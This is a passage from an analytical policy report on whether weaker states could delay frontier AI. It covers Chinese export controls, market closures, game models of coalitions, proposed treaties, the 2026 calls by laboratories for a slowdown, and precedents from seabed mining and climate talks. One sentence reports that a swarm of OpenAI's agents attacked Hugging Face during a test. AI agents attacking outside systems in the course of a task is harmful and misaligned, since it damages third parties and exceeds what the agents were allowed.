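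The effects appeared within weeks, as exports of magnets to the United States fell in April and May and Ford temporarily closed a plant in Chicago. Evli's *Mutually assured recession*, an asset manager's commentary, attributes the truce that followed to the damage both countries were suffering, since American tariffs of 145 percent had nearly ended trade between them. It is therefore hard to say how much the magnet restrictions alone contributed to the truce.

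The second round is easier to interpret. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists, as Cui recounts in *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. Ten days later, China announced much broader controls, which added five more rare earths and, for the first time, covered some goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a ministry spokesman presented the controls partly as a response to the American ownership rule.

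One of the October notices required officials to review, case by case, any export meant for making advanced chips or for research on AI with possible military uses. This is probably the closest a country behind in AI has come to a supply control aimed at AI development abroad.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended its October export controls from 7 November 2025, before the most far-reaching parts took effect. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year as part of the same deal. The US government also announced that China would issue general licences for American users of rare earths, gallium and related materials, according to Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls*.

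China can still threaten to restore its export controls because it has extended their suspension only briefly. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension of its new rare earth controls was due to end, China extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that the ministry gave no further details. Later that month, China also extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. A ban on sales to American military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

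Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China never stopped requiring licenses for the first seven rare earths. Applicants have to explain who will use the material and for what. Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* describes the system as a form of surveillance that shows Beijing where foreign supply chains are weak. This resembles Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, although China gets the information from its customers' paperwork rather than from a network hub.

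The controls won China a concession on American technology restrictions within about a month, but they also led the United States to look for other suppliers. In June 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that China had "cornered the market". Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* treats the remark as a sign that Washington's thinking had changed. In early 2026 Vice President JD Vance gathered ministers from more than 50 countries to work on breaking China's monopoly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hopes to end the dependence in two years, though a new mine typically takes nine years.

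No public evidence suggests that the controls delayed a frontier AI model. China used them to get relief from American tariffs and export rules, and it set aside the notice about chips and AI once it had a deal.

### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on its own AI. The draft would add 40 technologies to an existing catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The exports it would ban include models trained on the country's most sensitive data and certain AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure.

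Under the draft, a model would be restricted and need a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), or ranked among the world's ten best. 荣 (2026), in the Chinese magazine *南风窗*, counts three Chinese models above the size limit: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, so the open versions of Kimi and Qwen would not need a licence, while ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, still would.

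Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft controls would apply when a company transferred the underlying technology or installed a restricted model abroad. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's commerce ministry says it wants to protect national security and prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own. The ministry also says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the catalogue targets no particular country.

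Another aim is probably to keep Chinese companies from moving abroad. In 2025 Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported that by July officials were already considering controls that would cover foreign purchases of technology start-ups.

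These controls would do little to slow American AI, because American laboratories are ahead and rarely need to import Chinese models. Countries that rely on free Chinese models have more reason to worry. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) described meetings between officials and leading companies about restricting overseas access even to unreleased models. Nine days after that report, Xi promised to help other countries develop AI and to promote Chinese open models. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes this contrast as a decision about how much to share. If China's best models stopped being free, the models available to these countries would fall further behind the frontier, and the countries would depend more on Washington.

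### Closing a market

Countries that control no chokepoint in the AI supply chain can still restrict what AI companies sell to them. The usual means are safety and privacy rules, taxes on digital services, limits on sending data abroad, and bans on government purchases. All of these can reduce a foreign company's income, but they may not slow its research.

An American laboratory with revenue of 100, including 20 from the EU, would lose at most 0.6 to a 3 percent tax on its European sales. Losing the whole European market would cut its revenue by 20 but free the chips that served European customers. If computing power is scarce, the laboratory could sell that capacity elsewhere or use it to train its next model. Closing the market would slow development only if the lost income mattered more than the freed chips, for example because investors lost confidence.

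American tariffs also suggest that a market has to be enormous before closing it hurts exporters much. The United States is the world's largest importer but buys only about 13 percent of world imports. When its tariffs cut Brazilian and Chinese sales there in 2025, both countries found other customers and set records for total exports.

Taxes on digital services are a particularly poor way to obstruct AI, because a government that collects a percentage of sales benefits from those sales continuing. France taxes certain digital revenues at 3 percent and Britain at 2 percent. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

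Privacy authorities can act faster and more drastically. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and a way for users to object to having their data used in training. OpenAI continued developing new models during the suspension.

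### Telling obstruction from ordinary regulation

Companies often describe any rule they dislike as an attack on innovation, and governments can disguise an attempt to obstruct AI development as a safety rule. Three questions help distinguish ordinary regulation from obstruction: what does the government say it wants, do its own companies face the same rules, and does the measure slow development abroad? The table applies these questions to measures discussed in this report.

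| Measure | Stated aim | Same rules for domestic firms? | Effect on development abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls on China | National security and a lead over China | No | Substantial |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth notices | National security | No | None visible; suspended |
| China's draft AI controls | National security, preventing misuse | They restrict Chinese technology | Probably small |
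| Digital services taxes | Revenue | Yes, but most large payers are American | Very small |
| European preference for local cloud services | Independence from foreign suppliers | No | Very small |
| EU AI Act | Safety, rights and wider use of AI | Yes | Probably small |

American chip controls come closest to meeting all three tests for obstruction. Former National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan described their purpose as keeping "as large of a lead as possible". No single test is enough, as the other measures show. Nearly every government cites national security, so stated aims are weak evidence. Unequal treatment usually points to protectionism, since a government may favour its own cloud companies without caring how fast American AI advances. Effects abroad are the most informative evidence, but they are hard to measure and can be accidental.

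The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the law critics most often accuse of holding AI back. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk, so its developer must also test for serious dangers and report incidents.

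These rules apply to anyone who sells in the EU, including European developers such as France's Mistral. Most of the largest models are American or Chinese, so foreign companies bear more of the burden. But the Act exempts military systems and research that has not reached the market, and a law meant to slow a rival's laboratories would probably cover both.

A developer that objects to European rules can keep its product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a model from Europe, citing uncertainty about regulation there, but released it elsewhere. This mainly hurt Europeans who wanted to use the model. The EU's AI Act could have a greater effect if companies changed how they trained models for every market to comply with it, but testing and documentation cost little compared with training a frontier model.

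The EU has since postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Rules for uses such as hiring and credit had been due in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

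A government trying to slow foreign AI would have little reason to grant this delay. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that the rules were too burdensome, including for European businesses. The delay is weaker evidence about the rules for frontier models, because the high-risk duties mostly concern how people use AI. Even so, it is consistent with a government wanting its companies to adopt AI sooner. The Act is ordinary regulation by all three tests.

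### What chokepoint holders have done with their power

The Netherlands and Japan, two of the strongest chokepoint holders, have already helped to slow AI development, but they did so for the leading state. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, and in 2023 both countries restricted exports of other advanced chipmaking equipment. They gave up sales to a large customer to stay on good terms with an ally that protects them. ORF Middle East concludes from China's response that a country can get around even a severe chokepoint through sustained investment.

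Neither Taiwan nor South Korea has tried withholding supplies from American AI. Both have sold as much as they can make and have benefited greatly from the boom. Most advice to such countries assumes that they want to stay in the supply chain. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends building leverage in selected areas while keeping trade open. Leicht argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that a middle power should make itself so useful to a superpower that cutting it off would be too costly. That strategy depends on trading supplies for access, and a country that stopped deliveries to slow AI would lose its claim to be a reliable partner.

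The record therefore supports the view that governments use chokepoints mainly for access, income and protection. But it covers only a few years, when most governments with chokepoints gained from AI and none faced a lasting cut-off. A supplier permanently shut out of frontier AI would have less to lose by withholding supplies, particularly if several suppliers acted together.

China already has more reason than the others to use its power in this way. It is America's main rival, does not depend on American protection and can withhold rare earths with little harm to itself. But its own AI industry needs foreign memory and smuggled Nvidia chips, so an export control that stopped factories in Taiwan or South Korea would hurt Chinese laboratories too. Washington would also probably tighten its chip controls in response.

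That restraint may weaken as China makes more of its own chips. But China's hold on rare earths will also weaken if new mines and refineries open elsewhere. There may therefore be a period when China has less to lose by using the controls and knows they will soon give it less leverage. It would then have the same reason to act early as Fearon's declining state.

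## Why several states would have to act together

Countries that tried to delay frontier AI together would have a better chance of succeeding than one acting alone, and they could share the burden. But a delay would help countries outside the group as much as its members, so each country would prefer that others do the work. Economists call this a collective-action problem, and it can stop a group from acting even when every government in it wants the delay.

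### A game with ten countries

Suppose ten countries expect to lose from rapid AI progress abroad and can delay it only if at least six of them withhold supplies and close their markets. The delay is worth 30 to each of the ten, including those that did nothing. Each country that takes part loses 5 from reduced trade and retaliation, even if the effort fails.

| Other countries taking part | Payoff from taking part | Payoff from staying out |
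|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 25 | 30 |

There are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody takes part, because a country that started alone would lose 5 and achieve nothing. In the other, exactly six countries take part. If one of the six left, the delay would end and that country's payoff would fall from 25 to 0. The other four have no reason to join, since they already benefit from the delay without taking part. A group of seven would not last, because any member could save 5 by leaving without ending the delay.

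All ten countries prefer the second outcome, but they could form 210 groups of six, and each country would rather be one of the four that contribute nothing.

Taking part is worthwhile only if a country has more than a one-in-six chance (5 divided by 30) of being the member that decides whether the group succeeds. If each of the other nine is 50 percent likely to take part, the chance that exactly five do is about 25 percent, so the country should join. That chance falls to 7 percent if each is only 30 percent likely, because the group will probably be too small, and also if each is 80 percent likely, because the group will probably succeed anyway. If the leading state can raise a participant's loss from 5 to 8, joining is never worthwhile under this kind of uncertainty, because the chance of being the deciding member would have to be almost 27 percent and it cannot exceed 26 percent.

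### How the leader can break the group

Each of the six members gets 25 from a successful delay. The leader can end the delay by offering one of them something worth 26, such as guaranteed access to its best models. If the members have already paid their costs, the other nine countries then lose 30 each.

If members of the group distrust each other, the leader can break it up with offers worth much less to them than the delay. Suppose the leader privately offers each of two members a deal worth 10 to leave. A member that stays gets 25 from the delay if the other also stays, but loses 5 if the other leaves. It should therefore accept the deal unless it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to refuse.

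Real countries also differ in how much they could slow AI. The Netherlands could do far more than six countries that only buy AI, so the leader would probably approach the Netherlands first.

### An agreement that starts without the superpowers

A group of researchers has designed a treaty for middle powers that tries to address these problems. They argue that most middle powers have an interest in stopping anyone from building superintelligence, and that these countries can begin before the United States or China agrees. The treaty would accompany a separate set of limits on AI development, checked by inspections, and is meant to pressure other countries into accepting those limits.

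The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world output and world population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons as precedents for such trade restrictions.

Penalties would increase as a country outside the limits did more dangerous research. They would start with tighter export controls and move through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to use force in self-defence. All members would impose each penalty at the same time, when the country crossed a threshold announced in advance.

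The 20 percent rule means that a government can sign without giving anything up until others have signed too. In the ten-country game, a rule that nobody had to act until six had signed would remove the risk of losing 5 for nothing, but each country would still be tempted to stay out and let six others sign. The treaty might also take effect well before it had enough members to delay anything. If the rule in the game required three members instead of six, those three would keep taking losses without success until three more joined.

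The population requirement is harder to meet than the output requirement. The EU, Britain, Japan and Canada have about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, but only about 8 percent of the world's people. Adding India would be enough. Otherwise, the group would need several very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Some of these countries may care more about getting cheap AI than about stopping superintelligence.

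### Whether membership would snowball

The researchers expect the treaty to attract members faster as it grows, because staying outside would do a country more economic harm. The game can include this effect by making each member's trade restrictions hurt every outsider.

| Harm from each member to each outsider | Members needed before another country gains by joining | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
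| 0 | Exactly 5 | None join, or six |
| 1 | 5 or more | None join, or all ten |
| 2 | 3 or more | None join, or all ten |
| 6 | 1 or more | None join, or all ten |

Once the group is big enough, even a small penalty for staying out solves the free-rider problem, because states do better by joining. A larger penalty reduces the number of members needed before other states start to join. But "none join" remains an equilibrium in every row, because a group with no members cannot punish anyone.

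If countries making up a fifth of the world economy closed their markets to American AI companies, the penalty on the United States would probably be small, because computing power is scarce and the companies could sell theirs elsewhere. Withholding chipmaking machines or memory would hurt much more. Whether other countries start to join the coalition therefore depends less on its reaching 20 percent of the world economy than on whether a few suppliers of these goods join.

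The researchers expect the United States and China to join last. Whichever joined first could isolate the other and severely weaken it. China has some reason to join first, since a halt that bound both countries would keep it from coming second. But it would have to stop its own laboratories while the American ones might still be running. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the state behind needs a stronger reason to stop than the leader does, so this last step looks doubtful unless the treaty has already slowed American AI.

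### Retaliation and late timing

Acting together is meant to spread the damage from retaliation. If the United States can inflict 30 units of damage in total and spreads it evenly, each country loses 5 in a group of six, as in the game, or 10 in a group of three. But if the United States concentrates on one country, that country loses 30, which is as much as the delay was worth to it. Canada gave way when it faced American pressure alone over its digital services tax.

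The researchers accept that Washington could put pressure on members one by one. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, though a country might be reluctant to sign a treaty that threatened it with them. They rely mainly on conviction to keep members from defecting. A government that expects superintelligence to end its independence, even if nothing goes wrong, would be hard to tempt with a trade deal, while one that joined to protect its exporters would probably accept.

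Timing is the other difficulty. The researchers think diplomacy and economic pressure could be enough if countries act early. Once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. The researchers hope economic isolation would then slow its programme long enough for middle powers to prepare a military deterrent.

That is the least believable part of the plan. Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons, and past attacks on nuclear programmes offer no precedent for it. The treaty is probably most useful if it can work through trade, so it would have to start before the leaders in AI expect to win soon.

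### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that does not join such a group can ally itself with one superpower, a strategy the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if that superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war along the way and then respects its ally's independence.

Suppose a government puts these chances at 70, 80, 85 and 50 percent. Multiplied together, they give the wager only about a 24 percent chance of success. But a treaty may also fail, and the superpower may be less generous to a government that joined one. If the chance of restraint then falls from 50 to 25 percent, the wager's chance of success falls to about 12 percent. If a successful treaty is as good as a successful wager, trying the treaty first is the better choice when its chance of success is above roughly 14 percent.

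That comparison applies to middle powers deciding as a group. Individually, most countries would improve the treaty's chances very little by signing it, so each may choose the wager even if all of them would be better off with the treaty.

Forethought recommends a more active version of the same alliance, in which allies help the United States against China in return for access. It considers it unclear which of the two countries would reach superintelligence first or win the industrial expansion that followed, which gives allies some bargaining power. This bargain is better than hoping for restraint later, but any American promise would still be subject to the commitment problem.

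### A coalition led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence built with present methods likely to cause human extinction, instead proposes a halt led by the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which others with significant power or leverage over AI could join later.

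The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the agreement would allow. Governments would find existing AI chips, move them to monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. People could keep using existing AI.

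Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but the pause was not enforced elsewhere, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. Nearly every other country would have to take part eventually, but the two superpowers would have far more means of persuading them than a group of middle powers would.

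MIRI proposes rewards as well as penalties. Members would get access to supervised computing power for approved uses, and poorer ones would get technical help. These rewards matter because monitoring outsiders is expensive relative to a small country's economy, though the founding members would pay for most of it in the early years. Outsiders would lose access to chips and face bans on the AI services they sell. A country that withdrew would have twelve months to help neutralise its chip clusters, and members could still act against it if it then raced for superintelligence.

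If the United States and China both joined an agreement, free-riding would be less serious. Outsiders could still recruit researchers or improve their methods, but without chips they would struggle to overtake anyone. Getting the two rivals to agree is difficult, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist yet. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adds that an agreement between the two would be harder to extend if AI development spread to more countries or if fewer states were clearly aligned with either side.

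Under MIRI's plan, a weaker state would get the delay without organising it, but would have little say over how long the halt lasted or who could resume first. The middle-power treaty would give it more influence but is less likely to succeed. The two plans could also follow one another, since the treaty proposal suggests MIRI's rules as an example of the limits the treaty could enforce.

### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

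On 12 September 2026, the heads of the leading American laboratories began to call for slower AI development, which countries behind in AI might also want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to rise more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test that summer. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

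Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes how he ranked possible agreements with rivals by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by testing models before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a broad slowdown or pause.

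In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a prisoner's dilemma, each wary of slowing down alone. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that under Amodei's plan, a few powerful laboratories in one country would agree on how fast the technology should advance. Gomez competes with these laboratories, but governments outside the United States have the same cause for concern.

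On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

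Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. Anthropic would meanwhile wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

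### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow its development. During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI.

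At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

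Xi's position fits the interests of a runner-up, but a government worried about accidents would say the same. An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict and later help with inspections, but it does not limit anyone's computing power.

### What weaker states gain when the leaders slow down

Restraint by the leaders makes it easier for other countries to influence the pace of AI. A government that asks for a limit on that pace now has allies inside the American industry, so fewer countries might be needed. But restraint also reduces what is left to gain. Suppose the leaders' own slowdown provides 20 of the 30 that each country in the game would get from a delay. Pressing for the rest would then gain a country only 10, so it should give up its 5 only if it has at least an even chance of deciding the outcome. More governments may be tempted to leave the slowdown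 to the laboratories.

The possible delay is still very short. In the earlier example, a state valued each year before the transition at 5 and each year after it at 1. A six-week delay is worth about 0.5 to that state, which loses 80 from the transition as a whole. A country that needs years to retrain workers or build an industry gains almost nothing from six weeks.

A state's position also depends on what it fears. If it fears loss of control, even a slowdown that leaves the United States in front is useful, and the state can support Amodei's plan without asking for anything else. If it fears becoming poor or weak, the same slowdown may disappoint it. Amodei wants to keep export controls on China, and in his September essay he presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up America's lead, so China would be accepting a slower race that it still expected to lose.

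Smaller countries could end up worse off if the United States and China made an agreement without them. A joint system for deciding who may train large models could keep out newcomers such as Cohere and make other countries more dependent on American and Chinese companies. Smaller countries would probably gain more by asking for seats in the talks and guaranteed access than by asking for a longer delay.

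### Middle-power coordination in 2026

Middle powers already cooperate on AI, mostly to get more of it. European countries jointly buy supercomputers through EuroHPC and let researchers and companies use them. At Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to act together, and said Canada was working with other democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". He wanted independence and did not ask for slower progress.

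Some of the countries that an obstructing group would need most already work with the United States, the leader in AI. Cooperation on safety usually includes the United States. The network of government AI safety institutes began work in November 2024 with members including Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It compares methods for testing models but has no power to block a model. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica to secure the AI supply chain, with partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain.

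None of these arrangements aims to delay frontier AI, and there is no public sign that any government has adopted the 20 percent treaty.

Sceptics think a broader group could agree on little. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a slowdown was possible in theory, but that the coordination required was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She was speaking about companies and governments in general. Middle powers also have differing interests. South Korea profits from selling memory chips, India worries about its software exporters, and Japan relies on American troops, so a treaty that suited all three would probably require very little of them.

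The sceptics' doubts about a group formed to stop superintelligence are persuasive, because few governments yet believe in the danger strongly enough to accept the losses involved. A group with a narrower aim is easier to imagine. If the United States cut off foreign users again, as it did in June 2026, several supplier countries could threaten a joint response unless it restored access. They would share a goal, could tell whether they had achieved it, and would not have to carry out the threat if it worked.

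## Past attempts by expected losers to delay a technology

Some governments have also wanted others to develop earlier technologies more slowly. Since the 1970s, countries have had long disputes over deep-sea mining, replacing oil and growing genetically modified crops. The governments that objected used treaties, votes and import permits. These cost far less than bombing a nuclear reactor and, unlike refusing to build a railway at home, could affect other countries. Some objectors delayed the change by years, while others gained nothing. The outcome depended mostly on whether the people promoting the change needed the objectors' consent.

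### Metals from the deep sea

Large areas of the deep ocean floor are covered with polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps of ore that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. By the 1970s, companies from several rich countries were testing ways to collect them. Countries that mined the same metals on land expected prices to fall. In 1970 the UN General Assembly had declared the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind". This meant that land-mining countries could help write the rules for the seabed when governments negotiated a new law of the sea between 1973 and 1982, even if they had no ships to mine it themselves.

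The markets most at risk from the nodules were cobalt, which brought in 21 percent of the export income of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), and manganese, which brought in 9.5 percent of Gabon's. Zambia relied on the four metals more than Zaire did. They earned 87.7 percent of its export income, compared with 64.3 percent of Zaire's, according to the United Nations' *Possible impact of the convention, with special reference to article 151* (1982). But nearly all of Zambia's share came from copper, and the nodules would add little to the world's copper supply. Canada, a rich country and one of the largest nickel producers, also wanted limits.

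Land producers won a ceiling on nickel production from the seabed, for up to 25 years, in Article 151 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) still contains the formula. The ceiling started from the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before the first mine opened, and then rose by 60 percent of any further growth. If the world used 700,000 tonnes in the year before those five years began, and consumption grew by 4 percent a year, the ceiling would start from about 152,000 tonnes.

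| | First year of seabed mining | Tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| World nickel consumption (tonnes) | 886,000 | 1,261,000 |
| Most that seabed mines could supply | 172,000 | 397,000 |
| Left for mines on land | 714,000 | 864,000 |

Mines on land would have kept all their existing sales and given up only part of their growth. The treaty reserved 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise, a mining company that the new seabed authority would run, and capped any single operation at 46,500 tonnes. At first, that would have left room for only about three large private operations.

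The formula would have helped Canada much more than Zaire. Zaire had helped to win the limit, but the limit left cobalt, its most exposed export, almost unprotected. Nodules of a typical grade contain 1.3 percent nickel and 0.25 percent cobalt. If a plant recovered 90 percent of the nickel and 60 percent of the cobalt, the first year's 172,000 tonnes of nickel would come with about 22,000 tonnes of cobalt, when the world produced roughly 30,000 tonnes of cobalt a year.

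The Reagan administration refused to sign the Convention in 1982, partly because of the production limits. A 1980 law already allowed the American government to license its own companies to mine the seabed. Britain and West Germany also stayed out, and without these countries the new system would have had little money and few miners. In 1994 governments negotiated a second agreement to win them over, and it removed the limits. It applied provisionally from 16 November 1994, the day the Convention took effect, so the limits never restricted nickel production.

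Land-based producers in developing countries were instead promised an assistance fund, paid for by seabed mining companies and voluntary contributions. The United States still did not join.

No company had begun commercial mining of the international seabed by 2025, but the land producers caused little of the delay. Metal prices were weak in the 1980s, and the United Nations had already reported doubts that companies would rush to start, because nodules would probably cost more to mine than some deposits on land. Legal uncertainty may also have deterred some investors, though nobody knows how many would otherwise have gone ahead at the prices of the time. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law, which would let American companies mine without the UN body's approval.

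A country that wanted to limit AI would have a weaker legal claim than the countries that mined minerals on land had against seabed mining. No state owns the deep seabed, so every state could demand a share in governing it, but an AI laboratory in California is under American law. Seabed mining companies also needed secure title to their sites, because banks are reluctant to finance a mine that somebody else might claim, while an AI company needs nothing comparable from other countries.

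It is more relevant that the treaty's supporters gave up the limits to attract the countries that had the money and the technology. Supporters of the middle-power treaty against superintelligence, which would start without the United States and China, could be tempted to do the same when they tried to bring those two countries in.

### Oil exporters in the climate talks

Saudi Arabia gets about half its economic output and 70 percent of its export income from oil and gas, so a successful climate treaty would cost it a great deal. *Striving for No* (Depledge 2008) describes the country's approach to climate negotiations as "systematic obstructionism", meaning that it has used delaying tactics over many years and throughout the process, not just on one or two issues.

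Oil exporters had their most valuable success before the first annual climate conference, held in Berlin in 1995, where governments had to adopt rules of procedure. Officials had drafted ordinary rules that let a two-thirds majority decide if every effort to reach consensus failed. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters insisted on consensus alone. Depledge (2024) recounts in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* that American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies helped them. The lobbyists passed notes to delegates so openly that the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

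The climate convention required governments to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so the oil exporters could keep majority voting out by continuing to object. The United States and France also made a compromise harder, because they did not want a majority of poorer countries deciding how to spend rich countries' money. Almost thirty years later, the voting rule was still a draft, and conferences still decided nearly everything by consensus.

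This gives Saudi Arabia less than a full veto, because nobody has defined consensus and the chair decides whether an objection counts. Governments adopted the climate convention itself over oil exporters' objections. In 2010 the Mexican chair overruled Bolivia. In 2012 the chair in Doha ignored Russia, and in 2015 the French chair announced the Paris Agreement without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak. But in 2009 six countries prevented the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord.

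The chairs of UN climate talks probably find some countries easier to ignore than others. De Pryck, Viola and colleagues (2025), in *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, point out that poor countries send small delegations, which struggle to attend parallel meetings or keep arguing through the night. Saudi Arabia sends skilled negotiators and, unlike many Western governments, does not mind a bad reputation. Other oil exporters can stay quiet and let it object for them. Free-riding of this kind weakens most coalitions, but it does little harm here because one determined member can obstruct on behalf of the rest.

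In the 1990s Saudi Arabia also asked for compensation for the oil income it would lose. By the mid-2000s it wanted money to diversify its economy, and it now promotes carbon capture technology, according to *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023). Negotiators discuss these losses as "response measures", which has become the fourth most common substantive subject on the talks' agendas, ahead of science and adaptation.

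Donors never agreed to pay the compensation Saudi Arabia demanded, but the demand still slowed aid to countries threatened by storms and rising seas, because Saudi Arabia insisted that the two subjects move forward together. Depledge and colleagues regard response measures largely as a bargaining chip. They may be right, but the losses are real, and a government that sincerely wanted compensation would also have refused to let other business go ahead without it. An offer of money would have tested Saudi Arabia's sincerity, but nobody made one.

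Obstruction of this kind costs little compared with the revenue it might protect. Suppose a country earns $200 billion a year from oil, and a treaty would reduce that by $10 billion more each year until it reached zero in the twentieth year. Delaying the treaty by five years would earn the country an extra $900 billion over those twenty years, ignoring interest. Even a 1 percent chance of such a delay would be worth $9 billion, far more than the cost of sending a delegation. Farhana Yamin, a long-standing participant in the talks, told E&E News that oil-dependent countries benefit hugely from every year of delay because it brings them a year of "unimpeded revenue".

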